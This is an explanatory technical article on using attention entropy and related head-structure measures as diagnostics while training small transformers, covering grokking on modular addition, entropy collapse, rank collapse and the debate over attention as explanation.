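# Attention entropy and head-structure measures as training diagnostics in small transformers

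## Attention heads and abrupt learning in small transformers

Transformers, which include most current large language models, are neural networks that process sequences, most often text. Their distinctive component is the attention head, which carries information from some positions in the sequence to others. For every input, each head produces a table of weights showing how much each position draws from each of the others. Researchers summarize these tables during training with a few measures, such as how widely a head spreads its attention (its *attention entropy*), how similar the heads in a layer are, or how closely a head follows a known pattern. These measures have attracted most interest in small networks that learn a task abruptly, after a long period in which the usual measure of progress barely changes.

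### From tokens to predictions

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Most work on training dynamics uses a simpler form, the decoder-only transformer, which predicts the next token in a sequence from the tokens so far. A token is an item from a fixed vocabulary, which is a word or a piece of one in a language model, and a single number or a symbol such as "=" in the arithmetic tasks below. The network first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers (128 in several of the small models discussed here), and adds a second list that encodes the token's position.

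These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer usually has a set of attention heads and a small feed-forward network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, since every layer reads from it and writes to it, and it does no processing of its own. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at a position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the network's prediction.

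Attention heads are the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers can at best predict the next token from the current one.

### One head, step by step

A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The names suggest a lookup: a query matches some keys better than others, and the better a key matches, the more of its value comes back. To measure the match between reading position *i* and source position *j*, the head takes the dot product of query and key and divides by the square root of their length *d*:

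score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

Next, the causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so that the network can't use the token it is learning to predict. Softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives attention weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. Masked positions get a weight of exactly zero, because *e* to the minus infinity is zero.

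In this example, the head computes the row for "=" in the three-token sequence "5 8 =". The queries and keys have length 4, and the dot products are invented.

| Source token | Dot product | Score (divided by 2) | e to the score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |
| = | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |

The fourth column sums to 11.107, and each weight is the row's entry in that column divided by this sum. If the three value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), their weighted sum is 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.090 × (0, 1) + 0.245 × (1, 1), or about (0.910, 0.335). A final matrix maps this result to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds it to the stream at the position of "=".

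The mask removes nothing from this row because "=" comes last. In the row for "8", it removes "=", so the weights might be 0.5, 0.5 and 0. In the row for "5", only one position remains, so the weights are 1, 0 and 0 whatever the head has learned. The three rows form the head's attention matrix for this input.

Dividing by √d makes the row of weights much less concentrated. Without it, the same dot products would give weights of 0.867, 0.016 and 0.117. Dot products tend to grow with the dimension of the vectors, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large ones make the training signals through softmax extremely small.

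A head's queries and keys determine which positions it reads from, while its values and output matrix determine what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable. An attention matrix therefore shows the routes along which information can travel, but not what information travels along them.

### Why a layer has several heads

A position may need information from both the token just before it and the first token in the sequence. A single head can split its weight evenly between them, but the result is an average. With values (1, 0) and (0, 1), the head returns (0.5, 0.5), and it would return the same if the two tokens changed places. Two heads can read the tokens separately and write them into different parts of the residual stream. Vaswani and colleagues gave this as their reason for using several heads. They used eight per layer, each an eighth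 of the model's width, which kept the total computation close to that of one full-width head. The heads in a layer run independently and their outputs are added together, so the design doesn't prevent two heads from learning the same function.

### Training, checkpoints and seeds

Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers in all its matrices. (People also call these "weights", but they are distinct from attention weights, which the network computes afresh for every input.) At each step the training program runs a batch of examples, computes the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right answers low probability, and works out which small change to each parameter would reduce it. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, write the step as

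θ ← (1 − λ)θ − η · (gradient of the loss)

where θ stands for the parameters, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. The factor (1 − λ) shrinks every parameter a little at each step, so whatever the loss does not keep supporting fades away. In AdamW, the optimiser behind most of the experiments below, the shrinkage per step is the learning rate times the weight decay setting. A learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, both common choices, take off 0.1% per step, and a parameter that receives no other push halves in about 700 steps.

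A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved at one point in training, which lets researchers later measure things they had not thought of during the run. The openly released Pythia language models come with 154 checkpoints per run: the starting point, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousandth step to 143,000. This spacing limits what researchers can conclude about timing, because a change that takes 300 steps late in training can start and finish between two checkpoints.

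The random seed, which fixes the starting parameters and usually the order of the data, strongly affects training, so a claim about when a network changes needs evidence from several seeds. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed ten seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes as they learned to continue a repeated string. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds learned the task, though at scattered times, while at smaller sizes some never did. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that results on an addition task fall into a high cluster and a low one across many seeds, so a researcher can pick a seed that shows a breakthrough or one that shows smooth improvement.

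### Why researchers use small models

In a synthetic task, generated by a short program, the correct answer is always known, and often so are the positions the model should attend to. Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer, eight-head transformer to read 16 random bits and produce 16 new ones, each of which depends on exactly three of the originals. A fixed table lists those three bits for each output, so an observer can compare the attention matrix with it. Natural language has no such table because, as they note, no single attention pattern is correct for predicting the next word. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, give much the same reasons for working with one or two layers, and add that large models mix too many influences to disentangle.

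Small transformers also take little compute to train, so researchers can repeat a run that fits on one GPU dozens of times with different seeds and settings. The results may not hold in larger models, though, and the only way to find out is to look for the same effects there, as both of these groups did with Pythia.

### Grokking on modular addition

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) report the best-known case of abrupt change in a small transformer. They trained two-layer networks with four heads per layer and about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of operations such as addition modulo 97, where the sum wraps round to 0 on reaching 97. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 12 is next to 13. They trained each network on part of a table and tested it on the rest.

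In their most striking run, on modular division, the network got nearly all of the training half of the table right within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. They called this late generalisation grokking. It was typical when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise. With more data, training and held-out accuracy rose together. On some operations, the network failed to generalise even when trained on 95% of the table.

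In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes. Their network had one layer and four heads, and learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The input is "a b =", and the network gives its answer at the "=" position. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) write in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* that one-layer transformers on this task have since become the most widely studied setting for grokking in transformers.

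The trained network represents each number as an angle on a circle, so adding two numbers means adding two rotations, and sums past 113 wrap around automatically. For each candidate answer *c*, it computes a cosine that peaks when *c* equals the sum. A single cosine barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct one. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The network adds the cosines from five such frequencies to separate the correct answer more clearly from the wrong ones.

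The heads help to form the products of sines and cosines that this requires. Almost no attention goes from "=" to itself, so each head divides its weight between *a* and *b*. The split depends on the inputs, ranging from nearly all on one to nearly all on the other. Averaged over all inputs, the split is about even, as it might also be for a head that had learned nothing.

Knowing the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could test earlier checkpoints for them. They computed the loss with only those frequencies left in the output (restricted loss) and the training loss with only those removed (excluded loss). Three periods appeared:

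- Memorisation, up to about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data, here a single step). Training loss falls, and the five frequencies play no part.
- Circuit formation, to about epoch 9,400. Training and test loss both stay flat. Excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, so the network is coming to depend on the circular method even for pairs it had memorised.
- Cleanup, to about epoch 14,000. Weight decay strips out the memorised answers, which cost more in parameter size than the general method. Test loss drops suddenly.

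On this account, the visible jump comes only after the network has built the mechanism behind it. The evidence for the mechanism is strong because it includes interventions. In four further runs, removing the key frequencies from the output made performance worse than chance, and removing everything else improved it. All five runs finished memorising at around epoch 1,400 but went through the later periods at different times.

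The role of weight decay is less settled than the three periods suggest. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without it or some substitute such as dropout, which switches off random units during training. But Power and colleagues ran their division experiment for over a million steps with no weight decay, so it is not always necessary. It is well established that weight decay changes how quickly networks generalise. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) trained four-layer networks on half of the 9,409 pairs modulo 97, with at least ten seeds per setting. The time to generalise fell from 1,090 epochs to 83 as weight decay rose from 0.1 to 2. The networks only memorised when weight decay was far below that range, and they collapsed when it was 10.

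### The plateau and the drop

Grokking needs a limited training set that the model can memorise, but abrupt improvement can also happen when every step uses fresh examples, so that training loss and test loss coincide. In that setting, a small transformer's loss often stays high for a long time and then falls within a short stretch of steps, which Gopalani and Hu call abrupt learning. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) lists regression and recognising formal languages among the tasks where others have seen it. In language models, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tied a bump early in the loss curve to the appearance of heads that continue repeated sequences.

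Nanda and colleagues showed that abrupt drops in loss and grokking are closely related. They found that a transformer learning five-digit addition from an unlimited supply of random sums had sharp drops in loss, with no gap between training and test loss. The transformer grokked when its training data was restricted to 700 sums.

The task Barak and colleagues chose illustrates part of the reason for a plateau. The network sees a string of random bits and must predict whether the number of ones among a few of them, say three out of fifty, is odd or even. It isn't told which bits matter. Knowing only two of the three doesn't lower the loss, because the third flips the answer half the time. Their analysis shows that training gradually strengthens the right bits from the start, even though neither loss nor error reveals this progress. If training found the bits by random search instead, some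 runs would succeed early, but none did in a million trials.

The loss also averages over everything the network is learning. In the 16-bit task of Baherwani and colleagues, the overall loss falls in several jumps. When they plotted each output bit separately, they found that the jumps occurred as the network learned single rows of the hidden table, in an order that varied with the seed.

When the loss curve is flat, the network may be a hundred steps from solving the task, or it may be training from a seed that never will. Restricted and excluded loss can distinguish these cases, but only for a task whose solution has already been reverse-engineered, and Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the change will come. Attention weights are much easier to obtain because the network already computes them, and taking Verma's two summaries of them every ten steps added about 3% to the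 running time. There is some evidence that attention weights change while the loss is nearly flat. In a one-layer network trained on sums of neighbouring numbers, Gopalani and Hu found that the share of attention on the correct positions rose between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely fell.

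## What the entropy of one attention head measures

Each row of an attention matrix consists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1, so it has the form of a probability distribution over positions. The attention entropy of a row is the Shannon entropy of that distribution:

H(i) = −Σⱼ a(i, j) · log a(i, j)

Here a(i, j) is the weight that reading position *i* gives to source position *j*, and a weight of zero adds nothing to the sum. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat (dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits). Entropy is zero when the head reads from a single position and rises as the weight spreads out.

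Raising *e* to the entropy in nats gives the effective number of positions, which is easier to picture. A head that divides its weight evenly among *n* positions has an entropy of log *n* and an effective number of *n*.

| Weights on four positions | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.693 | 2 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.940 | 2.56 |
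| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.386 | 4 |

In the sequence "5 8 =", the attention row for "=" has weights of 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. Its entropy is 0.832 nats, or 2.30 effective positions. Without the division by √d, the same queries and keys would give 0.441 nats, or 1.55 positions.

Small weights add a lot to Shannon entropy. A head that puts 70% of its attention on one position and spreads the rest evenly over three others has a higher entropy than a head that splits its attention evenly between two. Other measures emphasize the peak more. *Rényi Attention Entropy for Patch Pruning* (2026), on image transformers, uses a family of entropies with an adjustable order that controls how strongly peaks count. As the order approaches 1, the result approaches Shannon entropy. At order 2, the effective number of positions is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, and the ranking reverses, with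 1.92 for the 70% head and 2 for the even split. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), on reinforcement learning for reasoning, includes a variant that keeps only the largest few weights and rescales them to sum to 1.

### The ceiling, and dividing by it

A row of attention weights has the highest possible entropy, log *T*, when it is spread evenly over all *T* positions in a sequence. A causal mask lowers this maximum to log *i* for the row at position *i*, which can attend to only *i* positions. In "5 8 =", the row for "5" always has entropy 0. The row for "8" has weights of 0.5 and 0.5, which give it its maximum of 0.693, and the row for "=" has 0.832 out of a maximum of 1.099. The mean of the three is 0.509, and the highest possible mean for a sequence of this length is 0.597.

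The maximum average entropy of a causal head over a sequence of *T* tokens is log(*T*!)/*T*, which is close to log *T* − 1 when the sequence is long. For 16 tokens it is 1.92 nats, while log *T* is 2.77. Perfectly even attention therefore reaches only 69% of log *T* at this length, so using log *T* as the maximum can make an untrained causal head look moderately focused.

The usual remedy is to divide entropy by its maximum, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* divides the entropy at each position by the log of the number of positions visible from there. It has to exclude the first position, where both the entropy and its maximum are zero. Image transformers usually have no causal mask, so every row has the same maximum, and *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) averages entropy over all rows before dividing.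 *Sparse Growing Transformer* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures only the last position, which can read from the entire sequence, and divides by the log of the sequence length.

Normalised entropy measures how close a head's attention is to uniform, not how many positions it attends to. A head that always splits its attention evenly between two tokens scores 0.5 when four positions are visible and 0.1 when 1,024 are, so it appears to grow more focused as the sequence gets longer. The effective number is a better measure of how many positions a head attends to.

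### Why the order of averaging matters

A head produces a new row of attention weights for every position of every input, so a published entropy curve is always an average, and its values depend on whether the entropies or the weights were averaged. Suppose a head puts all its weight on the first token for one input and all of it on the second token for another. Each row has an entropy of 0, so the mean entropy is also 0. Averaging the weights first gives (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of log 2, or 0.693 nats, and makes the head appear to split its attention between two positions.

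The entropy of averaged attention weights is never lower than the average of the individual rows' entropies. The gap grows as the attention rows differ more. For two rows, it equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and cannot exceed log 2.

Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, compute the entropy of each row, then average over positions, heads and examples. Baherwani and colleagues instead average a head's weights over a batch of inputs before computing entropy. Their task is to turn 16 random bits into 16 new ones, and they sum −s · log s over every pair of a new bit's position and an original bit, where *s* is the averaged weight. The total can reach 16 × log 16, or 44.4 nats, so their values are on a different scale from those of Zhai and colleagues.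 Because the sum leaves out attention to the new bits, it can also fall when a head's attention shifts to them from the original bits.

When entropy is computed from attention weights averaged over a batch, a head that reads only from the original bits scores low only if it reads the same few positions for every input. This suits the bit task, where a fixed table determines which positions are correct. It would be misleading for the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied, whose heads divide their weight between the two numbers differently for different inputs. If such a head gives the first number a weight of 0.9 on half the inputs and 0.1 on the other half, its mean entropy is 0.325 nats. The entropy of its averaged weights is 0.693 nats, the same as for a head that always splits its weight evenly. The entropy of the averaged weights could therefore stay constant during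 training while the head became selective.

Averaging over heads can similarly raise the entropy. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* averages the attention weights of all heads in a layer before computing the entropy. If a layer has two heads and each attends to a single, different token, the result is log 2, even though each head's own entropy is 0.

Averaging the entropies after computing them also loses information, namely how much they vary. A head that attends to one position half the time and evenly to 16 positions the other half has the same mean entropy as a head that always attends evenly to four.

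### How low entropy can go

The scores limit how far softmax can concentrate attention. If all the scores in a row are close to zero, the weights must be nearly equal. Zhai and colleagues formalized this as a theorem while studying entropy collapse, a fall in attention entropy to near zero that accompanies unstable training.

Let *X* be the matrix whose rows are the input vectors, and let W_K and W_Q be the head's key and query matrices. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The theorem uses a combined norm σ, which is the spectral norm of the product W_K W_Qᵀ multiplied by the spectral norm of XXᵀ. For every row,

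H(i) ≥ log(1 + (T − 1)β) + σ · √(T(T − 1)) · β / (1 + (T − 1)β), with β = exp(−σ · √(T / (T − 1)))

For a sequence of 16 tokens, the floor falls as follows.

| Combined norm σ | Largest weight in the most concentrated row | Lowest possible entropy (nats) | Effective number of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 2.77 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.345 | 2.42 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 0.921 | 0.49 | 1.63 |
| 10 | 0.9995 | 0.006 | 1.01 |

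The proof explains the steep drop. A row of scores, treated as a vector, can be at most σ long, and the lowest entropy comes from a row of that length. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the weights, so the lowest-entropy row uses none of its length on a shared offset, and its scores sum to zero. Zhai and colleagues show that it has one high score and *T* − 1 equal low ones, separated by σ · √(T / (T − 1)), or 1.033σ for 16 tokens. Softmax exponentiates this gap to give the ratio between the high and low weights, β. Each additional unit of σ therefore makes every low weight about 2.8 times smaller relative to the high one. For long sequences and large norms, the floor behaves like Tσe^(−σ).

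The theorem gives a lower bound on entropy and doesn't predict its value. When all keys are identical, all scores are equal and entropy stays at log *T*, however large the norm. The bound is also often too low to be informative. Many transformers rescale each input vector to a length of about √d before the attention layer, where *d* here is the width of the network. At a width of 128, this alone makes the norm of XXᵀ at least 128, so the bound is practically zero unless the product of the key and query matrices is small. The theorem does show that as the query-key product grows, the bound falls exponentially fast and stops ruling out entropy collapse.

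### What entropy leaves out

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) made early use of entropy on a trained language model in *What Does BERT Look At?* BERT is a transformer that reads text in both directions, and the version they studied has 144 heads. They averaged each head's entropy over 1,000 Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens. Some heads, mostly in the lower layers, spread their attention so widely that no word received more than about 10% of it, which makes their output roughly an average of the whole passage. In the last layer, attention from the special token at the start of the input, which BERT uses to judge whether one passage follows another, had an entropy of 3.89 nats, or 49 effective positions. Clark and colleagues thought this made sense because the token has to summarise the whole input.

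High entropy is fairly easy to interpret this way, but low entropy is ambiguous. A head that always reads the previous token has zero entropy and passes along local context. A head that always reads the first token also has zero entropy, but it may be doing almost nothing. BERT has four heads that put more than half their attention on the previous token and five that put more than half on the next. Clark and colleagues identified them by measuring attention at those positions, since entropy could not have separated the two groups.

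Entropy depends only on the sizes of the attention weights, not on their positions. Shuffling a row therefore leaves its entropy unchanged, and a head can switch to a completely different target during training without changing the entropy curve. Baherwani and colleagues show a head in a Pythia language model that changes its target as the model learns to complete a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". Before the model can do this, the head gives considerable weight to "John", and afterwards it puts most of its weight on "Mary". Entropy would fall as the head's attention narrowed, but it would not show that the target had changed. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* supplements entropy with the average distance over which a head attends, because a head can attend only to nearby positions and still spread its attention evenly among them.

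A single dominant position can also hide how a head distributes the rest of its attention. If a head gives 0.9 of its weight to the first token and spreads the remainder evenly over 15 others, its entropy is 0.596 nats, or 1.81 effective positions. Without the first token, and with the other weights rescaled to sum to 1, the entropy is 2.71 nats, or 15 positions. Such dominance is common in language models because of attention sinks, positions that receive a large share of attention whatever they contain. Chen and colleagues found that the heads with consistently low entropy in the language model Qwen3-0.6B mostly attended to sinks or nearby tokens. High-entropy heads picked out relevant tokens across the whole text, and switching them off reduced performance the most. A fall in entropy therefore doesn't prove that a head has become useful.

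Finally, entropy ignores the value vectors. In "5 8 =", with values of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the head's output is (0.910, 0.335). If the value for "5" shrinks to (0.1, 0), the weights and their entropy stay the same, but the output becomes (0.311, 0.335). *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) proposes a measure that registers the difference. It multiplies each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector relative to the output and by the cosine of the angle between them. (The paper uses value vectors that the output matrix has already mapped to the width of the residual stream.) The resulting contributions sum to 1, and a token's contribution is negative when its value vector points away from the output. In the example, the contribution of "5" drops from 64% to 10%, while its attention weight remains 0.665.

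The mismatch is large in practice. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Cirone found that attention weights alone explained 5.5% of the variance in contributions. When the first token in each sequence was excluded, attention weights explained 45%, and weight and direction together explained 83%. These figures only compare attention weights with the new measure, which might itself be wrong. Cunningham and Cirone provide stronger evidence by running deletion tests on four language models. They removed the value vectors of the tokens that each measure ranked highest or lowest, apart from sinks, and recorded how much predictions worsened. Contribution weights identified the important tokens best, and raw attention weights did worst.

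### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers already disagreed in 2019 about whether attention weights reveal why a model gave a particular answer. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that the weights mostly do not. They tested recurrent networks, which process text word by word and carry a running state, with a single attention layer on top. The tasks were mainly text classification, but also included question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

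"Attention is not Explanation" first compared each word's attention weight with how strongly the output responded to that word. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the average agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across data sets and classes. The paper then tested the effect of shuffling the weights. For one negative film review, this typically changed the predicted probability by 0.006, and in many other cases the output also barely moved, even when the original weights had a clear peak. A further test searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would change a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. The difference often came close to its maximum of log 2. One exception was the hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words give the diagnosis away and moving attention off them did change the prediction.

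Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting the first comparison but objecting to the artificial weights. The component that computes attention weights is trained together with the rest of the network, so replacing the weights by hand, separately for each text, does not show that any trained model would produce the replacements. The actual weights may also be one explanation among several, even if other weights could give the same answer.

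They also tested models with attention frozen at uniform weights. On a news classification task, this hardly changed the F1 score (0.960 instead of 0.964), so scrambling attention there reveals little about attention in general. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then gave the learned weights to a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, this network scored 0.753 with those weights, 0.699 when it learned its own, 0.404 with uniform weights, and 0.503 with alternative weights from a model trained to make the same predictions using different attention. The learned weights evidently contained information about which words mattered, though on a second set of medical records the alternative weights worked just as well.

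Both sides have a point, but the problem is partly avoided in the small transformers used to study abrupt learning. The answer in their tasks usually depends on tokens at other positions, and only the attention heads can move that information between positions. Jain and Wallace suspected that agreement was low because each state in a recurrent network already mixes information from many words. Agreement was much higher, between 0.48 and 0.84, in a simple network that encoded each word separately. A one-layer transformer resembles that simple network because each input vector to its heads contains only a token and its position. From the second layer on, each vector may also contain information from other positions, so the objection applies again.

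Later work has mostly stopped treating attention weights as explanations in themselves. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone should use attention to find out which inputs mattered, when saliency methods exist for that purpose. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that most of the original evidence came from classifiers, and argues for directly changing the attention of text-generating models and checking whether their behaviour changes as predicted.

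In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) warn that low attention entropy neither identifies what a model attends to nor implies better performance. They compared models on two grid puzzles that the models could solve after training on large grids but not after training on small ones. In Qwen3-1.7B, a decoder-only model, entropy followed nearly the same course through the layers in the version that solved the puzzles and the version that failed. In a model with a separate encoder, the two versions differed widely, and entropy in the successful one fell to about 1 nat in the final layers. The Qwen3 result shows that entropy can be similar in models that succeed and fail, but two hand-picked puzzles can't show how often this happens. To find out which part of the prompt a model relied on, the researchers had to block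 attention from one part at a time and measure how the probability of the correct answer changed.

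## What a fall in entropy means during training

Attention entropy usually falls as a transformer trains. The initial query and key matrices tend to produce small scores, so heads start by spreading their attention fairly evenly, then concentrate it as the matrices grow. A fall can be a good or bad sign. In published experiments, entropy has fallen as training diverged, as a network learned a new part of its task, and in a network that never generalised.

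### Entropy collapse

Zhai and colleagues introduced the term entropy collapse after tracking entropy in transformers for images, translation, speech and text. In a well-tuned image transformer, early oscillations in the loss coincided with sharp dips in entropy. When they doubled the learning rate, entropy fell to near zero and training diverged.

To test whether low entropy contributes to the instability, they forced it down during training. They trained an image transformer, which treats patches of a picture as tokens, for 100 epochs on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The network divided every attention score by a temperature, which they cut from 1 to 0.1 at the start of a chosen epoch. This multiplies every score by ten. In the row for "=" in "5 8 =", the scores of 2, 0 and 1 would become 20, 0 and 10, and entropy would drop from 0.832 nats to 0.0005.

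The effect of the cut depended on its timing. After a cut at epoch 10, during warmup, when the learning rate is still climbing to its full value, entropy in the first layer fell to near zero and training became unstable. After a cut at epoch 50, entropy dropped less and then recovered, but the model ended up less accurate than one trained without the cut.

Zhai and colleagues explain the difference by the curvature of the loss. They measured sharpness, the eigenvalue largest in magnitude of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, which indicates how fast the slope changes in the most curved direction. If a training step is too long for the curvature, it overshoots the minimum and lands at a higher loss on the other side, and the next step lands higher still. For the AdamW settings they used, this happens when sharpness exceeds about 38/η, where η is the learning rate. The cut at epoch 10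 pushed sharpness over this threshold, but the cut at epoch 50 did not.

Zhai and colleagues also tried other temperatures at epoch 10. Those below 0.15 destabilised training, while those between 0.16 and 1 caused a moderate dip in entropy from which the model recovered. Raising the temperature to 100, which flattens attention, temporarily reduced accuracy but did not destabilise the model, so a sudden change alone does not explain the instability. The experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of entropy, because a temperature of 0.1 also makes the scores ten times as sensitive to every later change in the queries and keys. Zhai and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether entropy collapse causes instability.

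Their remedy, σReparam, replaces each weight matrix *W* with

Ŵ = (γ / σ(W)) · W

where σ(W) is the spectral norm of *W* and γ is a single learned number that starts at 1. The new matrix always has a spectral norm of γ. Without this change, a typical update from an Adam-style optimiser has a spectral norm that grows at least with the square root of the matrix's width, so the norms of wide matrices can rise very quickly. That matters because the lowest entropy a head can reach falls exponentially as the query-key product grows.

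The standard image transformer diverged in seven of eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warmup. With σReparam, and without the usual normalisation before each sublayer, all eight runs converged, with an average accuracy of 81.4%. In a translation model with 100 encoder layers, 100 decoder layers and rescaled residual connections, two of three runs diverged without σReparam and none diverged with it. In a plainer design of the same depth, all three runs failed with or without σReparam.

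A healthy entropy curve does not guarantee a stable run, because not all instability comes with entropy collapse. In self-supervised image training, where the model learns without labels, Zhai and colleagues saw two kinds of instability. One began with very large gradients in the early layers, and the other came with entropy collapse. Freezing the layer that turns image patches into vectors prevented the first kind but not the second.

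Entropy also fell throughout the stable σReparam runs, but it stayed higher than in the baseline and declined smoothly, without the sudden plunge. A steady decline is therefore part of normal training, which suggests treating only a value near zero as a warning sign.

### Near-zero entropy in a healthy run

That alarm gives false positives. In *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup*, Qi, He and colleagues (2025) compared successful and failed runs and found attention matrices with almost no entropy in models that were training normally. In these matrices, nearly every position attended to itself. They call this benign collapse, and use malignant collapse for matrices that are both sparse and low in rank, which means they have few linearly independent rows. The model usually crashed when the collapse was malignant.

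With four positions and no causal mask, the extreme cases look like this:

| Attention matrix | Mean entropy (nats) | Rank | What each position receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every position attends to itself | 0 | 4 | Its own value vector |
| Every position attends to the first | 0 | 1 | The first position's value vector |
| Every position attends evenly to all four | 1.386 | 1 | The average of all four value vectors |

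Attention entropy is zero both when each position attends only to itself and when all positions attend to the same one. In the first case, the head moves no information between positions and acts as an ordinary linear layer, which may waste the head but does no damage. In the second, the head writes the same vector at every position.

Qi and colleagues trace the difference between benign and malignant collapse to the product of the query and key matrices. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions, and the largest is the spectral norm. The paper measures what share of the sum of the product's squared singular values comes from the largest few. For a head with 64 dimensions and equal singular values, the top four would account for 6.25%. In benign collapse the sum was spread fairly evenly across directions, while in malignant collapse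 a few directions dominated. In a successful run, the product's spectral norm rose to a moderate value and fluctuated around it. In a failed run, it rose slowly and then jumped to around 200,000 as the loss diverged.

They prevented this by limiting the learning rate whenever the spectral norm of an update was too large relative to that of the matrix it would change. With this limit, image transformers and a GPT-style language model trained stably without warmup. The method acts on the weights, not on entropy, so its success supports their view that the concentrated query-key product is the underlying problem and low entropy is one of its symptoms.

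Zhai and colleagues write that the attention matrix keeps a high rank during entropy collapse, but Qi and colleagues found low-rank matrices in their crashed models. The two groups studied different runs, and "collapse" may cover more than one kind of failure. Anyone who records entropy can also record the rank to see which description fits their own model.

### Rank collapse, at the other end of the scale

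The last row of the table shows a problem with high entropy. If every position attends evenly to all the others, every position receives the same average, and after enough layers the token representations become indistinguishable. Researchers call this rank collapse, referring to the rank of those representations. A low-rank attention matrix with zero entropy is therefore a different condition, even though it also makes a head's output uniform.

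*Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) derives both rank collapse and entropy collapse from one theory of transformers at the start of training. Its main variable is β, which sets the scale of the initial query and key weights. For a sequence of *T* tokens with normalised vectors, the scores in a row are random numbers with standard deviation β√(log *T*).

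The theory predicts a sharp change at a critical value of β, which is √2 when the token vectors are unrelated. Below this value, the many ordinary scores in a row together contribute more to the softmax sum than the few highest scores do, and attention is close to uniform. Above it, the highest scores contribute most of the sum. With 1,024 tokens, the critical value corresponds to scores with a standard deviation of about 3.7.

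For very long sequences, the average sum of squared weights in a row is zero below the critical value of β and 1 − √2/β above it. At β = 2 this is 0.293, or about 3.4 effective positions by the order-2 measure, regardless of sequence length. The initial random weights determine which positions these are, so the head starts training with its attention strongly concentrated on meaningless positions. In real sequences the change is more gradual, and Giorlandino and Goldt expect deviations to begin at about half the critical value.

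Skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output, counteract rank collapse by preserving the differences between tokens, but they can't undo entropy collapse. Under the theory, a model should therefore start with small query and key weights and strong skip connections. Giorlandino and Goldt tested this on a 60-layer BERT-style model, using simple stories as data, and found that models starting in either collapsed regime failed to train. In a one-layer model, small initial weights left entropy high at first, and attention became more varied as the model learned. Large initial weights quickly drove entropy to near zero, and the model learned poorly.

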